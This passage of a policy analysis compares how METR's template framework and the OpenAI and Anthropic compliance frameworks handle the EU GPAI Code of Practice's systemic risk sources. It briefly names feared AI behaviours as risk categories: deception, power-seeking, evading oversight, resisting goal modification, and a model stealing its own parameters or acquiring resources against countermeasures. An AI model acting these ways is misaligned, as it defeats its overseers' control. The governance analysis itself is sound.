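In an open letter that Uuk also covered, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example those about evaluation results. Their complaint applies strongly to the sources of systemic risk, because a provider decides which ones are relevant and need not report those it dismissed.

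The Commission's follow-up work has concerned other parts of the chapter. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk. In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Commission's AI Office reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Both documents may affect how well companies examine the sources, but neither changes or interprets the list.

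When the chairs finished the Code, they asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, for example every two years, and to provide continuous guidance in the meantime. As of early December 2026, Appendix 1 appears unchanged.

### METR's sample frameworks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has written a template for companies that need a Safety and Security Framework. It based the template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, on the third draft of the Code and revised it for the final text in August 2025, so the two versions show how one expert reader understood the change.

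In the earlier version, METR built the assessment around the four compulsory risks. For each, it planned a threshold for unacceptable risk, scenarios, tests and safeguards. Its six scenarios for cyber offence include a self-spreading worm and a model that steals its own parameters. Sources appear within these scenarios, for example as weak security or skill at finding software flaws, but METR did not list them by group. This fits the March draft, in which the sources were part of the scenarios.

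In the August version, METR named all three groups and gave examples of each:

| Group | Examples in METR's version | Items in the Code that METR left out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 11, including offensive cyber, deception and tool use | Infringing fundamental rights; long-horizon planning; evading oversight; controlling physical systems |
| Propensities | 8, including hallucination, bias and power-seeking | Lawlessness; producing misinformation or obscuring sources of information |
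| Affordances | 8, including lack of oversight and number of users | Release strategies; vulnerability to removal of guardrails; vulnerability to model theft |

METR used the groups only to select additional risks, and wrote that the four specified risks "are always selected". This matches the literal reading of Measure 2.1. Unfortunately, METR omitted the capability to infringe fundamental rights, which is most useful for finding those additional risks. A company that copied the template without checking Appendix 1.3 would miss the only capability that the chairs added in July.

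METR also called the third group simply "affordances", which it explained as "potential deployment contexts", a phrase close to the heading the chairs had dropped in March. In its November 2025 version, METR changed the phrase to "potential use contexts" and kept the three lists unchanged. It added that material changes to a model's affordances would lead to a new full assessment, in line with Measure 7.6.

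Other readers shortened the name in the same way, and the phrase "other systemic risk sources" has not come into common use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, refers to capabilities, propensities and affordances, as does CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### What signatories have published

Several well-known company policies were written before the Code was finished, so they cannot reflect its final list. These include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), both in the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

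In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The document serves as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. OpenAI adopts the four specified risks, in places almost word for word, but does not use the three groups to identify risks. Its tiers describe capabilities, meaning what a model "might be able to help someone do" or do on its own.

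The other two groups appear inside these tiers. In the highest tier for cyber offence, a model with added tools finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI thus treats access to tools, an affordance, as part of a capability. For loss of control, OpenAI repeats some of the Code's sources, such as misalignment and deception, but leaves out power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. One of its examples for the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources despite active countermeasures. This treats power-seeking as a capability and drops the question of whether the model is inclined to seek power.

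OpenAI can defend this approach for the tiers, because Measure 4.1 requires them to be based on capabilities. Its treatment of harmful manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. Manipulation is one of the four specified risks, and Measure 4.1 allows a signatory to do without tiers only for other risks, but OpenAI sets none for manipulation. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and argues, perhaps correctly, that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

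Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, and it sorts "model capabilities" into tiers. Anthropic wrote it for the Californian law, so it is weak evidence of how the company applies the Code.

Neither company has visibly adopted the chairs' classification, but both may use it in unpublished documents. Under Measure 1.4, signatories give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks, but Measure 10.2 requires them to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.
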